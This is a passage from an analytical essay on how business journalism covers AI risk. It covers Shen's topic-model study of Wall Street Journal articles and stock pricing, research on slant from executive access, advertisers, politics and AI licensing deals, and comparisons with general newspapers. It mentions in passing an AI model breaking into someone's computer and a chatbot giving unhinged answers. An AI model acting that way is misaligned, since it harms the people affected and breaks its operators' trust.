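Six days later, Anthropic actually delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said the delay could run longer if the company was not satisfied by January. He said publicly that no specific incident had prompted it, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

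Fortune's headline for Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) joined the pause and the rise with a "but", which makes sense only if readers expect caution to cost shareholders money. Fortune also described a delay in training as a pause on release, which is when a model starts to earn revenue.

The rise doesn't prove that investors welcome caution. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have taken that as a sign of strength. Amodei's announcement also proposed legal limits that would bind Anthropic's rivals. Separating these causes would take an event study, which compares share returns around an event with the returns investors would have expected without it. Still, 24/7 Wall St.'s rule that a delay means lost revenue and therefore a lower price failed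 the first time it clearly applied.

### Ten years of The Wall Street Journal

Shen's study covers far more journalism. Of 387,051 articles that the Journal published between January 2016 and December 2025, it identifies 7,787, about 2%, as being about AI risk. Their share of the Journal's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022.

Shen kept an article if it contained at least one term from each of two lists. The first has 33 AI terms, including "artificial intelligence", "neural network", "facial recognition", "chatbot" and "deepfake". Shen counted "AI" only in capitals, to exclude the surname Ai, and left out "LLM" because it can also mean a law degree. The second list has 139 forms of 22 words such as risk, danger, threat, vulnerability, crisis, worry and fear.

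The two terms can be unrelated. One article that passed was about Harvard's endowment. It described a threat from the government and mentioned AI in a remark from MIT about the technology's beneficial uses. The lists could also miss some stories because they leave out "harm", "bias" and "discrimination", though most long articles about a biased system would probably include a word like "risk".

Shen then ran the 7,787 articles through a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation, which uses counts of the words in each article to find groups of words that tend to occur together. Each group is a topic, and the model describes every article as a mixture of topics, for example 60% politics and 40% employment. Researchers must choose the number of topics in advance. Shen tried 16 values between 10 and 40, running the model from five random starting points for each, and chose 18, which gave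 the most stable topics and almost the most coherent ones.

To check whether the topics concerned AI harm, Shen read the 20 articles most typical of each, with a language model as a second reviewer. An article qualified if its title clearly named an AI harm or at least one full paragraph explained how AI caused or increased one. Of the 360 articles, 165 (46%) qualified. The articles were not a random sample, so that share may not hold for the whole collection, but the rise to 7.70% clearly includes many articles in which AI is not the danger.

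Shen dropped the four topics with fewer than five qualifying articles, including the two closest to ordinary market reporting. The topic with words such as "stock", "investor" and "inflation" had one qualifying article out of 20, and the topic with "analyst", "share" and "expect" had none. The Journal's most market-focused articles therefore mentioned AI and risk together but were almost never about AI harming anyone. This fits the idea that stories cover harm less as they focus more on prices, although topics made up of market vocabulary were always likely to have few qualifying articles.

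### From topics to types of harm

Shen then took four steps to match the remaining 14 topics to the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository sorts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into 24 subdomains within seven domains.

1. A language tool converted each topic's 50 most probable words into vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. Shen averaged them, with more weight on the more probable words.
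2. The same tool converted the title and definition of each subdomain into a vector.
3. Shen measured how close each topic lay to each subdomain, and compared the result with 5,000 versions of the topic in which random words of similar frequency replaced the real ones. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the real match beats the random ones.
4. A function called Sparsemax turned each topic's 24 scores into weights that add up to one and cut the weaker matches to exactly zero. Adding up the weights within a domain gives the topic's weight on that domain.

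The daily news factor for a domain follows from these weights:

F(g, t) = Σ_d Σ_k θ(d, k) × p(k, g)

Here d runs over the articles published on day t and k over the 14 topics. θ(d, k) is the share of article d that belongs to topic k, and p(k, g) is the weight of topic k on domain g. For example, the politics topic has weights of about 36% on misinformation, 30% on malicious actors and 34% on socioeconomic harm, while the employment topic has all its weight on socioeconomic harm. An article that is 60% politics and 40% employment therefore adds about 0.22 to that day's misinformation factor (0.6 × 0.36), 0.18 to malicious actors and 0.61 to socioeconomic harm.

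The factor rises with the amount of coverage, whatever its tone, so an article about a new safeguard can raise it as much as one about an injury.

| Domain in the MIT repository | Topics that feed it | News behind its peaks | Reliably priced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 4 | Cambridge Analytica, the Marriott data breach, AI-assisted phishing | No |
| Misinformation | 1 | Deepfakes, then the EU AI Act and other AI policy | Yes |
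| Malicious actors and misuse | 5 | Autonomous weapons, surveillance, drone warfare | No |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 10 | Automation, hiring freezes, data centres' use of power and water | No |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 0 | No factor | Not tested |
| Human–computer interaction | 0 | No factor | Not tested |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 0 | No factor | Not tested |

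Socioeconomic and environmental harm looks like the Journal's main concern about AI because it draws on ten of the 14 topics, but some of that breadth comes from business news. A topic built around "chip", "Nvidia", "revenue" and "sale" is assigned entirely to this domain, and so is one about start-ups, investors and carmakers. Only ten of the 20 articles reviewed for the first topic, and six of the 20 for the second, discussed harm from AI. A report on Nvidia's sales that included the word "fear" would raise the factor for harm to society.

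### What a weight of zero means

The Journal covered biased systems, people's overreliance on AI and the safety of AI itself, though the table could suggest otherwise. Shen's examples from the collection include an article about a "godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction, another on Microsoft's decision to limit its Bing chatbot after it gave unhinged answers, and a guide to ChatGPT which explains that some ways of asking questions increase bias.

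The zeros come from the matching step, where sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any negative result to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to one. If a topic scores 4.0 on misuse, 3.6 on privacy and 2.8 on AI safety, with the other subdomains far behind, the threshold is 3.3. Misuse then gets a weight of 0.7, privacy gets 0.3 and AI safety gets zero, even though all three scores are well above what chance would produce. Any subdomain that scores at least one point below the best match gets zero, however well it fits.

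Something like this may have happened to the topic built around "model", "ChatGPT", "researcher" and "human". It had the highest share of qualifying articles, 18 out of 20, and probably includes much of the writing on chatbots that misbehave. The matching assigned 71% of it to malicious actors and 29% to privacy. It also assigned a topic about students, schools and universities entirely to malicious actors and misuse, which is harder to defend and suggests that averaging the vectors of 50 words can produce poor matches.

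The zeros show that each of the 14 groups of words resembled another definition more closely than it resembled the definitions of those three domains. That could happen because the Journal wrote little about those domains, because it scattered such articles across many subjects, or because newspapers write about people and companies while the repository's definitions are abstract. Someone could find out which by reading a random sample of the articles and assigning each to a domain by hand. Shen read articles but recorded only whether each one concerned AI harm.

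### Which risks investors are paid to bear

Shen's main purpose was to find out whether these kinds of news affect investors' returns. Someone who owns shares in hundreds of companies hardly notices a harm that hurts one of them. But diversifying doesn't remove a danger that hurts many companies at once, so investors will want a higher expected return for holding the shares most exposed to it. Economists call this a priced risk. A reporter may therefore cover a biased hiring tool because its maker can lose a lawsuit, even though the risk earns investors no extra return.

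Shen first removed the predictable part of each daily factor, leaving the surprise in the news. Shen then estimated each US share's beta, which is how strongly its daily returns had moved with those surprises over the previous three months, after allowing for the general market and other standard influences. Every month Shen sorted the shares into five groups by beta and compared how the highest and lowest groups did in the following month.

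Only the factor labelled misinformation gave a consistent result. Shares with high betas on it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month (6% to 7% a year) more than shares with low betas, after adjustment for standard influences. A second test estimated all four factors together in 30 variations. Misinformation was statistically significant in every variation, and none of the other three factors was significant in any. The result for misinformation also held for the years before ChatGPT, so the later surge in AI news doesn't explain it.

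The evidence is weaker without the adjustment. The unadjusted gap between the two groups was 0.43% a month, with a t-statistic of 1.52, so chance could easily have produced it. Shen also ran 75 versions of the adjusted comparison, and only 24 were significant even at the lenient 10% level.

The betas are another reason for doubt. The highest and lowest groups differed in beta by 0.092 when Shen formed them. In the following month, when investors supposedly earned the extra return, the difference was 0.0044, about a twentieth as large. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because sorting on rough estimates tends to put shares with large errors in the extreme groups. But if the shares were barely sensitive to the news while investors held them, the extra return is hard to explain as payment for that sensitivity.

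### Whether "misinformation" is the right name

The misinformation factor uses only one topic, the one built around "Trump", "election", "policy" and "government". The factor is that topic's total presence in the day's articles multiplied by 0.36. Multiplying by a constant can't change whether a result is significant, so the test is really of how much political news about AI the Journal ran, and the label doesn't affect the result.

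A few of the factor's early peaks concern deepfakes and fake accounts, but most of the largest from 2021 onwards follow government action or industry promises. These include UNESCO's framework on AI ethics, the EU AI Act, the White House executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit on AI safety in Britain. "AI politics and policy" would therefore be a more accurate name. Shen says that the factor captures institutional responses as well as false information, but someone who reads only the abstract could think that investors were worried about fake news.

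Shen's explanation is that a surge in this news usually means the rules are becoming clearer. Shares that do well when the rules become clearer do badly when they are unclear, so investors want extra return for holding them. In support, Shen finds that companies with high betas tend to expand their assets faster, and earlier research found that companies invest less when policy is uncertain.

This explanation came after the result. The factor can't test it directly, because a bill that alarms every technology company raises the factor as much as a law that settles their doubts. Shen compared the daily surprises with changes in a well-known index of economic policy uncertainty and found a correlation of −0.045, which fits the explanation in sign but is close to zero. The index covers every kind of policy, which may be why AI barely affects it.

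News about rules affects many companies at once, which may be why only that news passed the test. Coverage of jobs and data centres also concerns much of the economy, but its effects could cancel out. Replacing workers lowers one company's costs but reduces another's sales, and a data centre that strains the local grid also brings revenue to the power company. Shen notes that the lack of a reliable price doesn't make these harms economically unimportant.

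All of this evidence comes from one newspaper, which is not purely financial. A general newspaper's AI coverage probably also grew steeply over the same ten years, and the same matching method might have produced zeros for discrimination and safety there too. Showing that writing for investors changes which harms get into print would require running Shen's word lists over a general newspaper for the same period and sorting both sets of articles by the harm they describe.

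## What pushes business coverage towards reassurance, hype or alarm

Shen's count of AI stories in one newspaper does not explain why reporters make such stories reassuring, breathless or alarming. Economists have spent two decades on that question, studying mergers, mutual funds, company earnings and accounting fraud. Nobody appears to have repeated their tests on AI coverage, so their findings apply to AI only by inference.

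Many economists would expect little slant in business news, because people read it to make money and should stop reading a newspaper that misleads them. *Political Polarization in Financial News* (Goldman, Gupta and Israelsen, 2022) cites earlier theorists' prediction that outlets will slant a story less when readers can check it afterwards, as they can with a weather forecast or an earnings announcement. Many claims about AI can't be checked this way. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, but readers may wait years to learn whether a model will replace accountants, and if a safety measure prevents a disaster, they may never learn how close it came.

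A story can be slanted without being false. When May Department Stores, of St. Louis, agreed to buy the Marshall Field's chain in June 2004, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch quoted the chief executive, who called it a "banner day", while the Wall Street Journal reported that the price was well above the highest analyst forecast. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Gurun and Butler, 2012) uses this pair to introduce its measure of slant, the share of an article's words that appear on a standard list of negative financial terms. The measure shows how negative an article's wording is but not whether the article is right, so the better studies compare articles about the same event or look at what happened next.

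### Access to executives

Reporters need access to chief executives, who prefer to talk to reporters who write kindly about them. Dyck and Zingales argued in 2003 that journalists give favourable coverage in return for access. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) summarises Dyck and Zingales's evidence that the press tended to present earnings the way the company's press release had. Reporters could have done this in return for access, but they could also have followed the press release because they were short of time.

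Xu (2024), in *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks*, ran a stricter test by comparing the Journal's and the Financial Times's articles on 651 mergers that both papers covered between 1997 and 2016. Connected reporters, defined as those who had covered the acquiring company at least twice in the previous year, wrote roughly 27% of the articles. They used 37% fewer negative words than unconnected reporters covering the same deal. Negative words make up only about 1.4% of a typical merger story, so the gap is about four words in an 800-word article.

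Reporters may choose to follow companies they already admire, so the admiration could come before the access. To account for this, Xu looked at companies whose connected reporter had left for a better job elsewhere in the six months before the merger, for reasons unrelated to the deal. In this smaller sample of 320 articles, the gap shrank to between a third and two-thirds of its original size.

Acquirers' shares gained more on the day a connected reporter's story appeared, but the advantage had gone after 40 trading days, which suggests that connected reporters did not simply know something good about the deal that others didn't. Their stories also contained fewer figures and about 10% more hedging words. In the long run, connected reporters were 17% more likely to take a job in the industry they had covered.

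Xu's threshold would count almost every reporter on the AI beat as connected, except those who cover it only occasionally, because a specialist may write about OpenAI twice in a week. If the merger result also holds for AI coverage, the reporters who know AI companies best also describe them most favorably.

A reporter who is kind to an executive won't necessarily reassure readers about AI, though. Some AI executives warn of catastrophe themselves, and a reporter who wants to stay on good terms with them may pass on their warnings as faithfully as their sales figures. Access to lower-ranking staff can instead lead to stories that companies don't want, as it did with Mills's report on employees' fears, which neither company would have chosen to publicize.

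Call, Emett and colleagues (2022), in *Meet the press*, surveyed 462 financial journalists and interviewed 18. Private conversations with companies were a major source of information for the journalists, who often faced a backlash after unfavourable stories. They also said they were more likely to write about a company if it was controversial, as AI developers are.

The journalist Dean Starkman makes the broadest version of the argument about access in his 2014 book *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark*. He separates access reporting, which relies on insiders and explains corporate strategy to investors, from accountability reporting, which investigates what companies do to other people. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, summarises his view that access reporters turn news into "a guide to investing". His main case is the subprime mortgage boom. Usher, in *Dean Starkman, The Watchdog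 That Didn't Bark*, describes one of Starkman's heroes, Michael Hudson, who was investigating the lenders in 2004 for the little-known magazine Southern Exposure.

Starkman chose his cases, so they show how the mechanism works but not how common it is. His distinction does help explain whose accounts reach reporters, which counting negative words can't. Bankers could explain the mortgage market, and borrowers could have explained that lenders were cheating them, but only the bankers had press officers. People wrongly refused loans by an algorithm are in the same position as those borrowers.

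### Advertisers

Reuter and Zitzewitz tested whether publications recommend their advertisers' products. They studied mutual funds because fees, past returns and star ratings are public, so a researcher can see whether a publication prefers an advertiser's fund to a similar one. They covered the magazines Money, Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney, as well as The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, from 1997 to 2002.

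The raw gap was enormous. In an average year, 84% of the fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in Money got at least one fund onto its list of 100 recommended funds. Among companies that hadn't advertised there, 7% did. But big advertisers also run more funds, and perhaps better ones. Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore estimated an equation for each publication, which in simplified form is:

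M = γA + βZ + δ

M is a fund's chance of a favourable mention in a given month, and A is what its company spent on advertising in that publication over the previous year. Z includes the fund's fees, returns, size, ratings and mentions elsewhere, along with the company's total advertising. The term δ limits the comparison to funds of the same type in the same month. If γ is above zero, then of two otherwise similar funds, the one whose company spent more on advertising in the publication is more likely to be mentioned favourably there.

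γ was clearly positive for all three magazines. Another $1 million of advertising raised the chance of a favourable mention from about 0.5% to 0.7% in Money, and from 0.2% to 0.4% in SmartMoney. Eight or nine of the 100 funds on Money's list seem to have owed their places to advertising. γ was almost exactly zero for the Journal and slightly negative for The New York Times, though the negative result could have been due to chance.

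The obvious explanation for the difference is that the magazines depended more on fund companies, which supplied between 15% and 28% of their advertising revenue, but only 3.8% of the Journal's and 1.1% of The New York Times'. The Journal column in the study also mostly reported news about funds rather than recommending them, so it offered fewer opportunities to favour advertisers.

Advertisers got more praise, but the effect of advertising on negative mentions was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Readers lost little money, since the advertisers' funds did about as well as the funds they had displaced. By analogy, an AI company's advertising might earn it a flattering product profile without keeping its chatbot's failures out of the paper, which would push coverage towards hype more than towards silence.

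Gurun and Butler measured the tone of news stories in eight American city newspapers, the Wall Street Journal and Dow Jones Newswires from 2002 to 2006, and found that the city papers used fewer negative words about companies based nearby. The evidence supported the explanation that these companies were buying advertising. It was mixed on whether thinly staffed papers were copying press releases, and it went against the idea that readers wanted good news about their employers.

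A successful company may both advertise more and deserve better coverage, so Gurun and Butler predicted each company's advertising from what the other companies in its industry spent. On this stricter test, the effect of local advertising more than tripled, while the effect of advertising in national newspapers became negligible. Xu compares the influence of reporters' connections with a figure from Gurun and Butler's paper, a 36% kinder tone for $200,000 a month of national advertising, but the stricter test doesn't support reading that figure as an effect of the advertising.

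One study found that the tone of newspapers in Pittsburgh and St. Louis followed local companies' advertising more closely after Craigslist, a free classified-advertising site, opened in those cities in October 2003 and took revenue from the papers. Hu (2024), in *Financial News Production*, finds more generally that when a publisher's advertising revenue changes, so do the quantity and quality of its financial news.

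A poorer newspaper is easier to influence, and AI companies can make newspapers poorer, as Google did to independent Turkish news sites when it changed its search algorithms. A technology company could therefore unintentionally weaken the independence of outlets that cover it, even if it buys no advertising in them.

### Readers who fear losses

Investors want early warning that a share is going to fall, which gives editors a reason to prefer bad news. According to *Stock Market Performance in the Media* (Ciccone and Rusche, 2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that the press was more likely to cover disappointing earnings reports than pleasant surprises, and that the companies it covered tended to do badly afterwards. If coverage does predict poor results, the tilt towards bad news was at least partly useful to readers.

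Goldman, Martel and Schneemeier (2021) explain why journalists might favour bad news even without nervous readers. In their model, companies know that traders learn about announcements through the press, so they make good news look better than it is. Journalists who want to inform traders therefore report more bad news, which companies distort less. On that reasoning, an AI developer's admission that its model broke into someone's computer deserves more space than its claim to have the best model on the market.

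Ciccone and Rusche also show that coverage can look gloomy even if editors have no preference for bad news. Suppose an index rises by 10 points on each of eight days and falls by 30 on each of two, ending 20 points higher. A programme that mentions only moves of more than 20 points reports two falls and no rises.

Between 2017 and 2024 Germany's main share index, the DAX, rose by 78%. Three research assistants watched 1,846 editions of the nightly news on ZDF, the German public broadcaster, and noted when it reported the day's change in the index. The DAX fell by about 10 points on average on the days when the programme reported it, and rose by about 10 on the days when it didn't. When the researchers simulated a programme that was equally likely to report a rise and a fall of the same size, half of the 20-point gap remained.

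The finding concerns what non-investors hear about markets, because ZDF serves the general public and a trading terminal shows every move, large or small. AI shares move more than an index, so they should get more of this coverage. Whether that makes AI look worse depends on whether their largest falls are bigger than their largest rises. Nvidia's 31% gain on 23 November shows that very large moves can also be rises.

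Alarm of this kind is about investor risk, so it gives editors no extra reason to report harm to anyone else.

People who own AI shares may want to hear that they were right to buy. Some theorists expect outlets to give biased readers what they want, and a site that depends on enthusiastic small investors would have an obvious reason to do so. The closest evidence, from Gurun and Butler, counts against this idea, because local papers did not seem to flatter companies to please local readers. But newspaper readers mostly don't own shares in local companies, and the idea remains untested for holders of AI shares.

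### Attention

In September 1993 the Seattle Times ran a front-page story about whether General Electric could buy Boeing, the city's most famous employer. General Electric never made a bid. A reader complained that the paper had run the story to sell copies, and said that for the first time he had noticed, the newspaper box outside his workplace was empty when he went home.

Ahern and Sosyura tell this story in *Rumor Has It* to introduce their study of 501 merger rumours that the press reported between 2000 and 2011. They traced each rumour to the article that first reported it and counted it as accurate if the target received a public bid within a year. Only 33% were accurate. Some of the others may have reflected real talks that collapsed, but the researchers found that the features predicting accuracy were unrelated to the likelihood of failed talks.

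Famous companies drew more merger rumours, and those rumours were less accurate. About 15% of the rumoured targets appeared on lists of the world's most valuable brands, compared with 1% of actual merger targets. Rumours were more reliable when the article named a price or a likely bidder, and when the reporter was older or specialised in the industry. They were less reliable when the article used words like "maybe" and "appears".

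Investors could partly tell accurate takeover rumours from inaccurate ones. Shares in the target rose 6.7% on the day of an accurate rumour and 3.0% on the day of an inaccurate one. The average target lost 1.4% over the next ten days, so investors had trusted the rumours too much.

AI news seems prone to the same problem, because the leading companies are household names and much of the coverage concerns products that don't exist yet. An anonymous tip about a secret model that frightened its makers, or one that will cure cancer, has the same appeal as the Boeing story. Outlets seeking attention have reason to prefer hype or alarm to a report that a company released a slightly better model on schedule. Such tips are also harder to check than merger rumours, which can be marked wrong once a deadline passes.

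### Politics

On 20 July 2004 the manufacturer 3M announced its earnings. The Wall Street Journal's headline was about a 25% rise in quarterly profit, while The New York Times' was about a fall in the shares and a disappointing outlook. That year 80% of 3M's political donations went to Republicans.

Goldman and colleagues used thousands of such pairs to test whether a company's politics affects how its business news is reported by the Journal, whose editorial page is conservative, and The New York Times, whose page is liberal. They collected articles from 1990 to 2016 about the 100 largest American listed companies and compared the two papers' coverage of the same company at the same time. They determined each company's politics from the campaign donations of its employees and its political action committee.

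The Journal gave more favorable coverage to companies that donated to Republicans. Compared with The New York Times, its tone was 27% more positive about a company that donated only to Republicans than about one that donated only to Democrats. It also ran 37% more articles about the Republican donor that mentioned share price gains. These figures compare the two extremes, and most companies are near the middle. The average company gave 54% to Republicans and 44% to Democrats, so the typical effect is much smaller.

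When reporters moved between the two papers, the tone of their articles depended on the politics of the paper they were working for, which suggests that editors or house habits matter more than reporters' own opinions. The pattern grew stronger after News Corp bought the Journal. It also affected trading, which was about 10% higher in the most politically extreme companies on days when the papers disagreed.

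Newswires have less room for this. *Political Affiliation and Media Distrust* (2026), a study of Dow Jones Newswires after the same takeover, notes that the newswire's items are mostly bare facts and figures and that its professional readers value accuracy. Those readers may still have grown suspicious. Goldman and colleagues cite an earlier working paper by Luo, Manconi and Massa, who found that shares in Republican companies began to respond less to the newswire's tone even though the tone had not become more biased.

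AI companies now have political identities too, and Anthropic's fight with the Department of War has made its own highly visible. If the old pattern holds, business sections could portray the same safety delay as prudent or self-important, depending on the outlet. Politics therefore adds disagreement between outlets more than it pushes the whole press towards reassurance or alarm.

### When the business press investigates

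The business press can also expose fraud before regulators do. Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, searched nearly 8,000 publications to see who had first reported frauds that the SEC had confirmed. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the press raised the alarm before the SEC in 75 of 263 cases (29%) between 1987 and 2002.

Business publications were more likely to do original analysis, while the general press mostly repeated allegations from analysts, auditors and lawsuits. Only the original analysis gave the market new information. According to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof*, Miller found no sign that advertising shaped the coverage of these companies, though reporters scrutinised some types of company far more than others. Reuter and Zitzewitz note that an earlier version of his test may have missed favouritism towards advertisers because it compared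 whole industries rather than individual advertisers.

*Nice odds if you can get them*, a commentary in Talking Biz News, takes a more sceptical view of the same figures. It calculates that 75 frauds is about five a year, in a country with more than 5,000 public companies. Reporters did the really hard work of getting information from private sources in just over 10% of cases.

The business press also routinely corrects companies. Tsileponis, Stathopoulos and Walker, in *The Monitoring Role of the Financial Press Around Corporate Announcements*, compared the wording of corporate announcements with the coverage that followed. Journalists toned down both good and bad news, but mainly the very good. This is evidence against the idea that reporters simply repeat what executives tell them, although Xu's connected minority may still do so more than the rest.

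The Journal's most celebrated investigation of the period exposed companies that had secretly backdated executives' stock options to days when the shares were cheaper. It built on a 2005 study by Erik Lie, a finance professor. A colleague of his later examined the shareholder lawsuits that followed (University of Iowa, 2021).

The victims in all of these successes were shareholders. Accounting fraud and backdated options take money from the people who read the business press, and the evidence is in documents that its reporters know how to read. Miller's result is therefore good reason to trust business reporters to find an AI company that inflates its revenue, but much weaker reason to trust them to find an AI system that harms people who own no shares.

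### Payments from AI companies

AI companies now have a more direct tie to the press because they pay publishers to license their journalism. Besides its deal with News Corp, OpenAI signed agreements with Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider, in December 2023 and with the Financial Times in April 2024. Axios announced in January 2025 that OpenAI would fund newsrooms in four American cities.

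The Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, part of it in credits for OpenAI's technology. That is about $50 million a year, which would equal about 6% of the roughly $800 million that Dow Jones and News Corp's general newspapers and broadcasters together earned in the year to June 2026. Reuter and Zitzewitz found no bias at the Journal, where fund companies supplied 3.8% of advertising revenue, and clear bias at Money, where they supplied 15%. These percentages measure different things, but they suggest that OpenAI's money is large enough to matter to News Corp without making favours certain.

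The Journal, the Financial Times and Axios have all disclosed their business relationships with OpenAI in stories about the company. But readers rarely learn how much each deal is worth or when the publisher will have to negotiate a renewal, which is when an angry partner could do the most damage.

The closest evidence on how a publisher's financial ties affect its coverage concerns banks. *Media Capture by Banks* (Durante, Fabiani and Peydró, 2020) matched leading newspapers in several European countries with the banks that had lent to them. Compared with how they covered other banks, newspapers were more likely to report their own lender's results when it made a profit than when it made a loss. This was true of financial newspapers as well as general ones. A licence to use a publisher's content gives an AI company less power than a loan gives a bank, since the publisher owes the AI company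 nothing, but both sides have a reason to stay on good terms.

Ownership is the strongest tie. An earlier version of Xu's paper, *Friends at WSJ*, found that companies with links to Rupert Murdoch received better coverage from the Journal after he bought it. The clearest case for AI is at a general newspaper, The Washington Post, whose owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

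These ties don't all push towards praise. Dow Jones sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024 for copying its articles, so the Journal's owner had one AI company as a customer while suing another. Axios already had its deal with OpenAI when it published Mills's report that OpenAI's own staff feared the company's models, so the money doesn't always prevent damaging scoops. It may still lead to gentler routine coverage, which is where Xu, and separately Gurun and Butler, found their effects.

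Nobody appears to have published a test of whether licensing deals change AI coverage, but a researcher could run one with existing methods. Using events that several papers covered, the researcher could check whether the Journal's tone about OpenAI changed, relative to its tone about AI companies without a deal, after News Corp signed with OpenAI in May 2024. Papers that never signed a deal would be the comparison group.

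Tone may be the wrong thing to measure, however, since a newspaper can protect a partner by leaving a story out. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* suggests a better approach, because it compares car makers' advertising with newspapers' coverage of their safety recalls. Regulators publish a list of recalls whether or not newspapers cover them, but AI has no equivalent list. Allmendinger and colleagues' 9,001 incidents could serve as one only if the people who compiled them had found many of the cases outside newspapers.

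## How business and general news outlets differ on AI

If executives, advertisers and licensing partners influence coverage, outlets written for investors should describe AI differently from outlets written for everyone. Few researchers have compared the two directly. Most content analyses pool many newspapers, and they show that general newspapers also treat AI largely as business news.

### Business news in the general press

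In 2018 J. Scott Brennen led a study of British AI coverage for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Across outlets, nearly 60% of the articles concerned companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites these figures along with similar research from Canada, which found that established media there covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics. Nielsen also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 published studies and found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

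Most of these studies cover the years before ChatGPT, but their findings still provide a baseline for judging the business press.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, analyzed 399 articles published between 2009 and September 2018 in five general newspapers: USA Today, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and The Washington Post. Business and the economy was the main topic of more than a third of the articles, and 65% of all 399 cited someone from a company.

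Coders recorded whether each article discussed only AI's risks, only its benefits, both or neither. Of the 143 business articles, 51 discussed only benefits and 15 only risks. The other 256 articles more often discussed only risks (74) than only benefits (45).

This complicates any comparison with the business press. If 80% of a newspaper's AI articles were about business, and it treated each kind of story as these five papers did, about 32% of its articles would discuss only benefits and 14% only risks. The figures for the five papers were 24% and 22%. The hypothetical newspaper would look much more favorable to AI simply because it ran more business stories.

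### The Journal beside the Times and the Post

Vicsek and colleagues' study of 208 articles appears to be the closest anyone has come to comparing a business newspaper with general ones. Its coders counted anything from a clumsy product to a threat to privacy as a cost, whether the article presented it as certain or only possible.

| Newspaper | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate | Neither dominates |
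|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |

Benefits dominated more articles than costs did overall because the Journal published nearly half of the articles. In the Times and the Post together, costs dominated 46% of articles and benefits 34%. The share of articles dominated by benefits was 24 points higher in the Journal than in the other two papers. That difference is about three and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The smaller difference between the Times and the Post could easily be due to chance.

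The percentages also don't show how much each paper published. The three papers ran similar numbers of articles in which costs dominated, with 27 in the Journal, 26 in the Times and 24 in the Post. But the Journal ran 58 favourable articles, compared with 23 in the Times and 14 in the Post.

The Journal emphasized economic benefits noticeably more than the other papers did, and mentioned most types of drawback in only a small share of its articles. The Post wrote more often than the Times about power, regulation and ethics, while the Times wrote most about AI's technical shortcomings.

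Shortcomings were by far the most common cost, appearing in 53% of the articles. A product that doesn't work is a problem for the company that sells it and for its shareholders, so a high score for costs doesn't necessarily mean that a newspaper paid attention to societal risk. In an article about the collapse of IBM's ambitions for Watson, its much-advertised AI system, the Times called the system "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype". That article would have been as useful to IBM's shareholders as to other readers. Concerns about bias, marginalisation and inequality, which come closer to societal risk, appeared in a quarter of the articles, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

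### Whom reporters quote

Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted as invested sources both the company's staff and university researchers who had helped build the system, since both have a reason to want it to succeed.

Benefits dominated in 71% of the 52 articles that quoted only invested sources, 46% of the 115 that also quoted someone else, and 12% of the 41 that quoted no invested source. Costs dominated in 71% of that last group, which includes articles that quoted nobody. Articles that quoted only invested sources were also almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future for AI as articles that quoted only people without a stake.

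Articles that quoted other sources were more critical. Costs dominated in 63% of the articles that quoted politicians or officials and in 56% of those that quoted former employees, such as Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company dismissed her. They also dominated in seven of the eight articles that quoted activists, but activists appeared in too few articles to have much effect on the overall tone.

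A story's subject affects both its sources and its tone, so the gap between 71% and 12% probably exaggerates the influence of the sources. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company that made the product, and a reporter investigating a faulty product calls the people it has hurt. The gap is therefore not evidence that adding one outside expert to a story would move it from the first group to the third.

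Among articles that quoted only invested sources, costs still dominated in 38% of those in the Times but only 7% of those in the Journal. The researchers read the critical articles closely and found that the journalists had added their own objections. Times reporters were apparently more willing to contradict a developer without quoting someone else who did.

This is weak evidence, however, because costs dominated in only 11 such articles across all three papers, and one or two more in the Journal would have changed its percentage considerably. It also doesn't show that Journal reporters copied press releases. Tsileponis and colleagues found that financial journalists usually tone down very good corporate news, and an article can do that and still leave AI looking mostly beneficial.

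### Favourable coverage without hype

The Journal was the most favourable of the three papers but used no more hype than the other two. The Post had the most sentences expressing spectacular hopes for AI and the most about extreme harm. In all three papers, such language tended to take up only a sentence or two and to come from people in the industry who were developing the product. For example, a Journal story about Amazon training Alexa to imitate the voices of the dead includes a claim that people are living in "the golden era of AI".

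Some Journal articles criticized AI hype directly. In "Why Artificial Intelligence Isn't Intelligent," Christopher Mims blamed the name for encouraging exaggerated hopes that had led to disappointment before. Karen Hao and Miles Kruppa described how Google, Meta and OpenAI were investing heavily in a technology that didn't always match its reputation.

One would expect this scepticism from a newspaper for investors, who lose money when they pay for a promise that a company can't keep. A business reporter can admire what AI already does for an insurer or a bank and still doubt its makers' forecasts. But the concern wasn't purely financial, as Hao and Kruppa also reported a warning from ethicists and researchers that exaggeration was distorting policymakers' understanding of AI.

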